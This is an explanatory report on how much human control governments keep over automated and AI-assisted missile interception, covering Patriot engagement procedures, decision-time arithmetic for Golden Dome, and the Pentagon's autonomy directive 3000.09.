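# Government control over AI in missile interception and targeting decisions

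## What is decided when a threat is intercepted, and who decides it

Missile interception means destroying an incoming missile, rocket or aircraft before it reaches its target, usually by firing another missile at it. Networks of satellites, radars, computers and launchers do this work, and the computers have made some of the decisions since the Cold War. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the same software, and private companies supply much of that AI. Governments therefore have to settle which decisions stay with their own officers, and how far they can rely on a product that someone else built and may be able to change. The United States has published more about this than other countries, so most of the detail here comes from American manuals and weapons.

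### From launch to impact

Patriot is the U.S. Army's main air and missile defence system, and 18 countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. When a ballistic missile flies towards a city guarded by a Patriot battery, the defenders must complete seven steps, together called the interception chain: detect, track, identify, assign an interceptor, authorise, fire and assess. A decision layer is a step at which a person, a program or both decide something.

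Satellites usually detect a missile launch first. Their data show where the missile started, which way it is heading and roughly where it will land, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual on countering air and missile threats. The decision at this point is whether the signal is a launch at all, and software does most of that sorting before a command centre passes on the warning.

Patriot's own radar then has to find the missile and follow it. Once the motor burns out, a ballistic missile coasts under gravity and air resistance on a course it generally cannot change, according to the U.S. Army's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense Operations* (2019), although some warheads can manoeuvre on the way down. A computer can therefore predict the rest of the path and the impact point, a calculation that no person does or could do in time.

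People have kept more control over identification. Joint doctrine gives crews a logic tree for sorting each track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Aircraft are hard to identify because both sides may fly the same type. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), the field manual for air defence units, accepts several grounds for calling an aircraft hostile, including an apparent attack posture and the lack of a proper friendly identification code. A missile on a ballistic arc is easier to identify. The manual recommends judging it by its trajectory, and software can apply that test with little help. The commander still has to choose how much error to accept. According to the Joint Chiefs, when many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, a commander may accept weaker identification, and more danger to friendly pilots, so that no "leaker" gets through.

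The next decision is whether to fire an interceptor, and which one. Patriot's control station ranks the threats and directs particular launchers. Israel's Iron Dome protects towns from short-range rockets. Its software also advises against intercepting rockets that will fall where they endanger nobody, according to a Pentagon account cited in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021).

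Patriot crews authorise launches from the engagement control station, which is housed in a truck and is the only part of the battery with people in it. According to CSIS, a tactical control officer approves the target and confirms that the rules permit the shot, and an assistant at the next console gives the launch command.

The computer then takes over again. It signals the launcher by cable or radio, and once the radar picks up the interceptor, the computer steers it close enough for its seeker to find the target. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* describes this sequence for the older Patriot missiles. People can still intervene after launch. A "hold fire" order requires the crew to stop missiles already in the air if technically possible, while a "cease fire" order lets those missiles continue.

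Finally, the crew and the radar have to determine whether the interceptor hit, because after a miss the defenders must repeat the assignment step with less time. In the meantime, an "engage hold" order can stop a Patriot in automatic mode from starting a redundant second engagement of the same target.

### Who holds the power to fire

The officer in the truck can approve a shot only because someone more senior has passed down that power, which is called engagement authority. In *FM 3-01*, it starts with the joint force commander, who runs all the American forces in an operation and appoints an area air defence commander, typically the general in charge of the air forces. That general controls what the Army's Patriot batteries shoot at because friendly aircraft use the same airspace. An Army colonel can command a Patriot battalion in every other respect but lack the power to open fire except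 in self-defence.

Commanders can delegate engagement authority down through regional and sector commanders to a battalion, battery, platoon or single team. The level may depend on the type of threat. For example, a high headquarters might keep decisions about aircraft but let the battery decide whether to engage ballistic missiles. Units that shoot down rockets and small drones at short range normally hold the authority themselves, since these threats would hit before a request could go up the chain of command.

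Rules of engagement set out when whoever holds the authority may use it. The crudest of these rules is the weapons control status. Under "weapons hold", a unit fires only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it fires only at targets identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. The rules also determine whether a battery needs permission for each target. It does under centralised control, while under decentralised control it fires without asking and a higher headquarters watches and intervenes by exception. The manual also describes "autonomous operations", in which a unit has lost all contact with headquarters and its human commander decides alone. The term does not refer to machine autonomy.

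Most of these decisions are made before any missile is launched. The joint force commander's staff draws up a list of critical assets, which may include population centres, and then a list of those that the available defences will cover. For the imagined city, the decisions might run as follows. Weeks ahead, the joint force commander approves a list that includes the city. The day before the attack, the area air defence commander declares that anything on a ballistic path towards a defended area counts as hostile, and delegates authority over such targets to the battery. That evening, the battery sets its Patriot system to engage such targets automatically, and when a missile appears at three in the morning, the system fires at it.

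People decided on that shot hours earlier, when they chose what kind of event to fire on. They had not seen this particular track. If the radar produces a false track that fits that kind of event, their decision covers it too.

Under *FM 3-01*, commanders may delegate authority but keep the responsibility. They can also take the authority back. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that after the second incident the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to engage, even in self-defence. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with the system since the late 1970s, thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often leaves no time to ask for permission.

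### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automated weapons describe the human operator as in, on or out of the decision loop. The positions differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire. With a human on the loop, it fires unless the operator stops it. With a human out of the loop, it fires without any involvement from the operator after activation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these positions to the classes in DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects its own targets but can be halted by an operator, and an autonomous weapon system needs no further operator action after activation.

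These are often three ways of running the same machine. Patriot, for example, can be switched between a semi-automatic mode, in which it will not fire until a person authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it will fire unless a person halts it. A 1987 U.S. Army manual lists a separate setting for identification, automatic or manual, so a crew could in principle let the computer identify targets but decide for themselves when to fire. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance to crews was to stay out of automatic mode, but they used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The equipment had included automatic mode from the start, and it was mainly the threat and the orders that changed. Hawley adds that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. By that reasoning, Patriot could also operate with people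 out of the loop.

Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets by itself, as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that this puts the human in the loop. The same article says the Israeli Harpy arguably has nobody in the loop, because it has been able to find, attack and destroy enemy radars unaided since the early 1990s.

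This probably explains some of the contradictions in public descriptions. CSIS calls Patriot engagements nearly autonomous, with a person needed only for the launch decision. That is right for semi-automatic mode but wrong for automatic mode. Watts and Bode, who catalogued 28 air defence systems, found that one analyst described Iron Dome as fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets, while the Pentagon said it always had a man in the loop. Both descriptions could be accurate for different settings. An outsider would need to know the mode and the rules of engagement on the day to tell what role a person played, and armed forces seldom publish those.

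### What AI adds to older automation

Most of the automation described so far follows rules that engineers wrote down. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile shield of the 1970s built to counter a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered air where mistaken identity is far more likely. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Iron Dome failed in a similar way in March 2018, when it launched interceptors at heavy machine-gun fire from Gaza. The general in charge of Israel's air defences blamed an over-sensitive system and said there had been no human or technical error. One advantage of written rules is that an engineer can usually find, read and change one that gives bad results.

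A learned model has no such rule to find. Its developers collect many examples, such as radar tracks labeled "warhead", "decoy" or "airliner", and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Such models are attractive because they may pick up differences that no engineer thought to specify. The model typically gives its answer as a score. If it gives a track 0.9 for "warhead", somebody must already have decided whether 0.9 is high enough to shoot at. That threshold sets the trade-off between confidence and risk that the commander used to make, and a software developer may have chosen it.

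AI can also help with fusion, the merging of data from many sensors into one picture. Some of this needs no AI. The Army's new battle network already lets a Patriot battery fire on data from other sensors. In July 2025, the general in charge of Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, named a command network of this kind as his top priority, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*. But *FM 3-01* states that air defence systems often do not work well together, and that people have to reconcile information that sometimes conflicts. Learned models could do part of that work.

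They can then rank the threats and recommend what to do about each. Software that informs, ranks or recommends without releasing a weapon is called a decision-support system. Scale AI, an American company, promotes a more ambitious version under the name "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks and present courses of action to commanders. The label "AI" needs some care, because the Pentagon used it for Iron Dome's advice on which rockets to ignore, even though older software could calculate where a rocket will land.

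When a model learns from examples, engineers can no longer tell much about its behaviour by reading its code. The code shows how the model multiplies numbers but little about how it will respond to a track unlike any in its training data, so testers have to run it and observe the results. A retrained version may also fail on cases that the previous version got right. For that reason, the Congressional Research Service notes, Pentagon policy requires new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates.

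### Two meanings of control

"Control" can mean an operator's ability to understand what a machine is doing and to approve or stop it. It can also mean a government's ability to inspect, alter and keep running a system that a company built, even if the company objects. Both are needed for final control, which is the ability of government personnel to authorise, refuse, stop or change what a system does, regardless of the software's output or its maker's wishes.

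A government can have full control of a weapon as its property while the officer giving the orders does not control when it fires. When Patriot shot down the F-18 in 2003, the Army owned the battery, soldiers ran it, and no company had a say in its use. The radar had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at battalion level, wanting only to be prepared, ordered the launchers to ready status. Because the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

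Suppose the same battery is in semi-automatic mode, with an officer approving every shot, and the software that ranks the tracks runs on a model the Army licenses from a company. The officer still controls the launcher. But the model is a dependency, something the system needs to work as tested but the user doesn't control. The company might forbid this use or replace the model with a version that ranks the tracks differently. In February 2026, a dispute over limits on use broke out between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Just Security reports that the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons was one of the points at issue.

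## How much time an interception leaves for a human decision

An officer can refuse a shot only if there is time to consider it. Officials also cite lack of time as the main reason for automating more of the interception chain. Rough arithmetic shows how many seconds a person has to decide on one threat, and how quickly a raid of many threats uses up that time.

### The time budget for one threat

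For a single threat the calculation is a subtraction:

D = F − T − I − C

The time left for a decision is D = F − T − I − C. F is the time from the threat's launch to the last moment when destroying it still helps. T is the time that sensors and computers take to detect the threat and track it well enough to aim. I is the interceptor's flight time, and C is the delay in sending messages between the sensor, the command post and the launcher. If D is zero, the interceptor must launch as soon as the computer has calculated where to send it. If D is negative, the interceptor cannot reach the threat in time, whether a person or a computer makes the decision.

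A short-range ballistic missile fired at a city 300 km away takes about 250 seconds to arrive on the most efficient arc, ignoring air resistance. This flight time is √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the distance in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The other figures are round assumptions, because they vary with the missile and the battery. If the battery has to hit the missile at least 10 seconds before impact, F is 240 seconds. A radar at the battery with a range of 100 km detects the missile about 185 seconds after launch and needs another 10 seconds to settle the track, so T is 195 seconds. After allowing 20 seconds for the interceptor's flight and 5 for communication, the officer has 20 seconds to decide.

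Now suppose a radar nearer the launch site supplies a good track 100 seconds after launch. The officer then has 115 seconds to decide, with the same missile, interceptor and crew. By sharing tracks this way, the Army's new battle network could give crews more time as well as more reach.

A slow drone leaves even more time. If it flies at 50 metres per second and a radar first detects it 20 km away, it takes 360 seconds to come within 2 km, and the defenders want to destroy it before then. Subtracting 30 seconds for tracking and identification, 10 for the interceptor and 5 for communication leaves 315 seconds, or just over five minutes, for a human decision.

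The hardest case is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when its engines are burning. The whole flight from North Korea to Boston takes about 40 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), but for most of that time the warhead coasts through space, where decoys can accompany it. President Trump's January 2025 order for Golden Dome called for interceptors in orbit that could hit the missile before it releases the warhead or any decoys.

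The society's physicists calculated the timing for two North Korean missiles. Sensors would detect the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch, and by 65 seconds a computer would have a firing solution, meaning a prediction of the missile's path good enough to aim an interceptor. The interceptor would have to hit the missile by 285 seconds, which leaves 220 seconds for both the decision and the interceptor's flight. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns faster. Sensors would detect it at 30 seconds, the firing solution would come at 45, and the interceptor would have to hit it by 165, which leaves 120 seconds. These deadlines assume that the defence leaves Alaska and some northern cities unprotected. Protecting Alaska as well would reduce the available time by 25 seconds for the Hwasong-15 and 20 seconds for the Hwasong-18.

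| Illustration (all times in seconds) | F | T | I | C | Left for a decision (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range missile, battery's own radar | 240 | 195 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Short-range missile, radar nearer the launch | 240 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 115 |
| Slow drone, timed from detection | 360 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 315 |
| Liquid-fuelled ICBM in boost phase | 285 | 65 | 190 to 220 | 0 | 0 to 30 |
| Solid-fuelled ICBM in boost phase | 165 | 45 | 90 to 120 | 0 | 0 to 30 |

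The ICBM rows use the American Physical Society's figures for detection and deadlines, with C set at zero because the society gives no separate figure for it. They show a range because the decision time depends on how many interceptors the government puts in orbit. Satellites circle the Earth, so only a few are near the launch site at any moment. If the defence reserves 30 seconds for a decision, each interceptor has less time to fly and covers less ground, and the constellation has to be denser. The society estimated how much denser:

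| Attack | Interceptors in orbit, no decision time | Interceptors in orbit, 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Geometry explains most of the difference between the two missiles. The area an interceptor covers grows with the square of the distance it can fly. With acceleration time taken into account, cutting the flight time from 220 seconds to 190 reduces that distance by about 15% and the area by more than a quarter. Cutting it from 120 seconds to 90 reduces the distance by about 30% and the area by half.

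Allowing more time for a human decision therefore costs more money. By the society's figures, which are based on estimates from 2012, building and launching one interceptor with its satellite costs roughly $19 million to $32 million. Adding 1,500 of them, to give someone half a minute to decide against ten liquid-fuelled missiles, would cost about $30 billion to $50 billion. The society notes that cheaper commercial launches could reduce such costs by a factor of ten or more, though perhaps with a loss of reliability that would be unacceptable in a missile shield.

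Frederick Lamb, who chaired the society's study, told physicists in April 2026 that a defence would usually need 30 seconds or more, after the earliest moment it could fire automatically, to confirm that a rocket was an ICBM on an attack path. Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, also wrote that a missile from the nearest Russian base could strike Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds. With 45 seconds for a firing solution and 30 to confirm the attack, the interceptor would have 75 seconds to reach the missile. He warned that so little time for decisions would increase the risk of firing by mistake.

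Some designs would leave even less time. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) modelled constellations with "release times" of 15, 30 and 45 seconds. Release time runs from the enemy launch to the moment the interceptor sets off, and includes detection, communication and any decision. At 15 seconds, they wrote, there would be "functionally no decision time", and the system might attack a peaceful space launch or a scientific sounding rocket. They included that case partly because their modelling suggested that a recent Congressional Budget Office estimate had used a figure in that range. A short release time keeps the constellation small, which gives anyone trying to hold down the cost a reason to choose one.

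### How large a raid one officer can approve

Individual approval is harder when there is more than one threat. If N threats arrive together, each approval takes s seconds, and k officers approve targets in parallel, the approvals take N × s / k seconds. The officers can approve each target individually only if that total is no more than D, the seconds available for a decision, so the largest raid they can handle this way is k × D / s threats.

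These estimates assume that each approval takes 10 seconds, which is enough to read a track's speed, course and identity but not to investigate much. One officer with 20 seconds can approve shots at two short-range missiles. A third would either get through or be engaged without approval. With the track from a forward radar, the same officer can handle 11. In the boost phase, 30 seconds is enough for one officer to approve shots at three ICBMs, so ten ICBMs would require four officers. In the drone case, one officer has time for 31 approvals. Approving shots at 300 drones individually would take one officer 50 minutes, or ten officers five minutes.

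An attacker can therefore overwhelm the approving officer before the battery runs out of interceptors. Spreading the raid out helps the defence, because each officer can then handle six targets a minute, at 10 seconds each. If targets arrive faster than that, a queue forms and keeps growing, and any target that an interceptor misses goes back into it.

More officers could approve more shots, but someone has to divide the targets among them, or two officers may send interceptors at the same drone. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that, according to an attendee at the Pentagon's August 2025 industry day for Golden Dome, American missile defence already requires a good deal of manual coordination between the services under time pressure. Shortening each approval to two seconds would let an officer with 20 seconds approve ten shots instead of two,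 but at that pace the officer could do little except accept the recommendation on the screen.

Beyond the limit, the officer can approve interceptions in groups. Software might sort the 300 drones into ten groups of 30 by course and speed, and at 30 seconds a group one officer would finish in 300 seconds, just within the time budget. But each approval covers everything the software has put in the group. In January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, a base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. The defenders fired no interceptor, and the attack drone killed three American soldiers. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) treats this as a failure to tell the two drones apart. With group approval, the same confusion could instead lead defenders to shoot down a friendly drone that the software had grouped with hostile ones.

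Commanders can also approve a rule in advance, as in the imagined city, and then no one gives approval during the raid. The U.S. Navy's Phalanx gun has long worked this way, firing at fast objects approaching a ship without further approval, and the Pentagon's autonomy directive makes an exception for time-critical defence of this kind. A ship in open water has few bystanders around it, but a rule for the air above an American city would have to account for airliners, police helicopters and falling debris.

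The last option is a veto, with the human on the loop. Inspecting each of 300 tracks for 10 seconds still takes 50 minutes, but the weapon now fires at the tracks nobody has inspected, whereas under individual approval it would let them through. Which default is worse depends on what is in the sky besides the drones.

A veto becomes manageable if software sends the officer only the doubtful tracks. If it flags 5% of 300 tracks, reviewing those 15 at 10 seconds each takes 150 seconds. The officer then relies on the software's confidence scores to identify the doubtful tracks, but a learned model can give a high score to a wrong answer.

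The interceptor's flight can add some time for a veto if the crew can destroy it in the air on a "hold fire" order, though this would add at most 20 seconds in the short-range case. But each cancelled shot uses up an interceptor, and cancelling a shot from an orbiting interceptor would also leave a gap in the constellation.

### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

Golden Dome's planners want one command network to handle all these threats. The Army's Patriot and THAAD batteries and the Navy's Aegis ships now each have their own sensors and interceptors. General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director, said in August 2026 that there should be no seams between them, and that the amount of data and the number of weapons made AI necessary. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) reports that the AI is mainly for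 combining data from military, commercial and allied sensors. Guetlein said AI is also needed to choose the best weapon for each threat, complete the fire-control loop and assess the damage, so it would have a role in nearly every step of the interception chain.

The time people have to decide on each shot depends partly on the size of the expected raid. The industry-day slides included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", which officials did not explain in detail. One attendee told Defense One that planners used to think about a dozen or so missiles from North Korea or Iran but now had to consider dozens or hundreds from Russia or China. The title of the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) suggests a narrower purpose, defence against a strike on the national leadership or an attack by a "rogue" state. If the government keeps to that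 purpose, the expected raid could be small enough for people to approve more of the shots themselves.

To deal with the limited time, Guetlein wants operators to be able to choose how much of the process runs by itself, "from none to fully automated", and expects them to move towards full automation as a fight speeds up. In September he said that in peacetime the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop".

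Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, ask who would adjust the level of automation. Someone has to decide that the threat has accelerated, and an enemy might learn what prompts that person, or the software, to increase automation. U.S. Northern Command has set up Joint Task Force Gold as the operational arm for Golden Dome's defences, according to Air University's *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say*, so the decision may well be made there. Choosing a headquarters would not settle which events justify changing the level of automation, or whether the software may change it on its own.

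In the boost phase, the slider needs enough interceptors as well as software. By the American Physical Society's figures, 16,000 interceptors could cover a salvo of ten solid-fuelled missiles if the interceptors fired automatically, but only four missiles if operators took 30 seconds to decide. A surprise attack would begin in peacetime, when Guetlein expects to have people approving the shots. The government therefore has to buy enough extra interceptors to allow for the decision time, or accept that human approval will let more missiles through.

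Gopalaswamy and Dant would deal with this by writing the orbiting interceptors' rules in advance and practising with them. They cite Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without human involvement, under rules rehearsed against thousands of real launches. The comparison is limited because a false siren sends people to shelters needlessly, whereas a false interception could destroy another country's space rocket. Also, nobody has had thousands of real ICBM attacks to rehearse against.

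In January 2026, Guetlein planned to have the command network ready by that summer. He called it a "glue layer" that would join the existing control systems, and planned to connect interceptors to it in 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* (2026). He hoped to demonstrate a first working capability by 2028. The consortium building the network had six companies in January and nine by August.

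Golden Dome's first two large tests took place in 2026, one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, said they were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the largest distances the programme had tried. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that Gibson wanted bigger tests over the following year, but in late August these still depended on funding from Congress. Such tests can show that a track from one service's radar reaches another service's launcher in time. Testers would also have to measure how long operators take to approve or refuse a shot as the number of tracks grows, to find out whether people can decide in the time that remains.

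The choices made for Golden Dome may also affect American forces overseas. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that those forces could later use Golden Dome's command system. Crews there would face short-range missiles and drones far more often than ICBMs.

### Replacing the crew or giving it more time

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, then head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said in August 2025 that he wanted a system that could identify a threat and "auto-select the right interceptor". His quoted remarks would still allow an officer to authorise the shot, although Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* presents the system as taking the human out. He also prioritised more sensors, intelligence and people over relying on autonomy alone. Extra sensors reduce T, and extra people raise k.

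Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile and space programmes, told Defense News in March 2025 that the Army would first define the functions people perform at every operator terminal and launching station. It would then identify the data behind each function, write down how a person uses those data to make a decision, and have programmers code algorithms to do the same. At certain "trigger points", the software would have to detect that it lacked the authority to decide and hand the decision to a human.

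This method usefully makes each transfer visible, because someone has to write the function down before a machine takes it over, and can object at that stage. One of Lozano's examples was checking that a system's clock agrees with satellite time, which few officers would mind handing over. Approving a target would presumably be on the same list. Lozano also said he wanted to save labour. A launcher today has a crew of at least two or three soldiers. For Golden Dome, he envisaged missiles in containers or in the ground, tested remotely and visited every couple of weeks.

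The most drastic staffing figure came from Dan Wald, director of AI at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. He proposed moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for fire control, with software recommending which threats to intercept, and thought this could reduce the people required from a dozen to "two men in a can". Most of the twelve probably do other jobs, such as tracking, identification and talking to other units, so the cut need not slow approvals. But it would remove people who might have noticed that a track looked wrong. If all twelve were approving targets, the remaining two would each have to work six times as fast to handle the same raid.

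Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, described a more modest role for AI in early 2026. She said it would sort through large amounts of data and "rapidly present options to decision-makers", according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*. This suggests a reply to those who want to remove the human for the sake of speed, since faster tracking and recommending leave a person more time to decide. However, Holmes also expected greater autonomy to reduce staffing.

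In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, requested proposals for software to combine video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports into a running picture of space and missile threats. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), results had to appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The alerts would carry confidence scores and support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or an automated process. Because the software would feed other machines directly as well as produce displays for operators, a buyer could install it to help an analyst and later connect the same output to an automated process. In a separate request for software to help carry out missions, the unit asked specifically for "operator-on-the-loop autonomous execution"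 of plans.

Against a drone that leaves five minutes, the difference between five seconds and two hardly matters. Such software would help more by sorting and identifying the drones, so that each approval took less time. A few seconds matter more in the boost phase, but software can save only some of them. Of the 45 seconds before a firing solution on a solid-fuelled missile, about 30 pass before the sensors detect it. Stein and colleagues explain that this figure comes from a 2003 study, which assumed that the missile first had to climb above the clouds, to about 7 km. Only better sensors could shorten that wait. Software could shorten the other 15 seconds, but it would still have to track the missile long enough to determine where it is heading. The American Physical Society accepts that machine learning and better sensors might increase the time available, but calls the improvement "as-yet-unquantified".

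Suppose AI saved 10 of those 15 seconds. An officer could use them to check whether the rocket was carrying a satellite. The programme could instead let each interceptor fly for 10 seconds longer, and by the same rough geometry it would need about a sixth fewer interceptors, or more than 2,500 out of 16,000. Cost would create strong pressure to choose fewer interceptors. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that Golden Dome would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, mostly for space-based interceptors, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

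Sometimes defenders lack the authority to act, which faster software cannot fix. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them, but Gopalaswamy and Dant write that it could not establish what they were for and that nobody had the authority to act.

The reply to full automation is therefore arithmetically correct, but an officer will get the saved seconds only if the government reserves them in the system's requirements. Lozano's trigger points also need reserved time, because software can follow its instructions and still return a decision with three seconds left, when a person can do almost nothing with it. The Army could prevent this by stating, for each function on its list, how many seconds must remain when the software hands it back.

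## What the Pentagon's autonomy directive requires of interception systems

DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, sets a general standard for human judgment, and requires senior officials' approval for some weapons. It sets no minimum time for a decision to fire. The directive dates from 2012, and the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Under it, three senior officials normally have to approve a weapon that picks its own targets, once before full development and again before troops use it. Many missile defences are exempt, but it is doubtful that Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors would be, largely because the exemption is for "local" defence.

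### How the directive classifies weapons

The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets, and as autonomous if it can select them itself. Operator-supervised weapons count as autonomous, but their operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

"Selecting" here means identifying a particular target or group for engagement. In a weapon that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, software may do almost everything else. It may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects, time the shot and guide the missile in.

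A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of aircraft. An officer who approves shots at 30 drones on a screen as one group during a large raid is probably selecting a specific target group, so the weapon stays semi-autonomous. This is uncertain because the directive's examples are formations that an enemy put together, while software would have grouped these drones by course and speed. A commander who decides in advance to fire on anything following a ballistic path towards a city has approved a general class. A battery that fires under that rule is acting as an autonomous weapon, even though a person wrote the rule.

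Patriot has both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and the directive treats such weapons as autonomous when the Pentagon decides whether they need senior approval. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids that review only if its users don't intend it to act autonomously in any mode. Because the test depends on intention, a weapon that could fire by itself after a modest software change may still count as semi-autonomous if nobody plans to use it that way.

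The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons, so software that only advises a commander largely falls outside it.

### Duties that apply even to exempt weapons

The directive requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can exercise that judgment before an engagement. For weapons that need senior approval, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment in the "planning and employment processes" envisioned for the weapon, a phrase absent from the 2012 version. The Congressional Research Service explains the standard as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which does not require manual control. On that reading, a commander who decided the day before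 what a Patriot battery would fire on may have exercised the necessary judgment.

The services must test each weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. For a missile defence, that should mean jamming, decoys and unfamiliar flight paths as well as practice targets on a known course. The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. An interceptor that loses its target, for example, should not search for another outside that area.

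The directive requires that trained operators be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 version added, as an example, that the display should show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. The officer involved in the 2003 F-18 shootdown needed this information, because he ordered the launchers to ready status without meaning to fire. The services must also certify that operators have been trained in what the system can and cannot do.

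Testing continues after a weapon enters service. After the first round of operational testing, the directive requires engineers to test any further change to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. They must run additional tests on any new or revised operating state, which describes the system's status at a given moment. A Patriot battery, for example, could have semi-automatic and automatic states. A change to the state transition matrix, which sets out which states can lead to which others, may require new tests of the whole system. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how much testing is required.

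These rules fit Golden Dome's adjustable automation well. If engineers allow the software to switch from human approval to automatic fire when a raid grows, they have added a path to the matrix. The rules apply less clearly to a retrained model, which might give some tracks higher scores than before without changing any state or path. The general duty to test changes would apply, but the stricter provisions might not.

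The directive's definition of failure calls for reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level. It adds that reducing them does not mean never engaging targets. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

### Who must approve an autonomous weapon

A full-page flow chart helps programme managers find out whether a weapon needs senior review. It comes down to four questions, and a yes to any of them sends the weapon through the ordinary procurement process instead:

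1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or will its users operate it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that fires on equipment, to defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that fires on equipment, to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
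4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

If all four answers are no, the weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

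Formal development of a major programme starts fairly late, at "Milestone B", after engineers have matured the main technologies. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the policy does not cover earlier laboratory work and field experiments, according to Breaking Defense. Fielding, however, includes putting a prototype into operational use. Golden Dome's managers could therefore test an experimental interceptor in orbit without senior review, but they would need that review before relying on it to defend the country.

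At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and limits each engagement in time and area, that the targeting logic accounts for risks to "non-targets", and that the programme has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, tests must have shown, for example, that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data and use. A working group of government staff gathers the information and can advise a programme on whether it needs a review at all. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz stressed that senior officials still make the decision.

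An approved weapon needs a new review if a later version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures.

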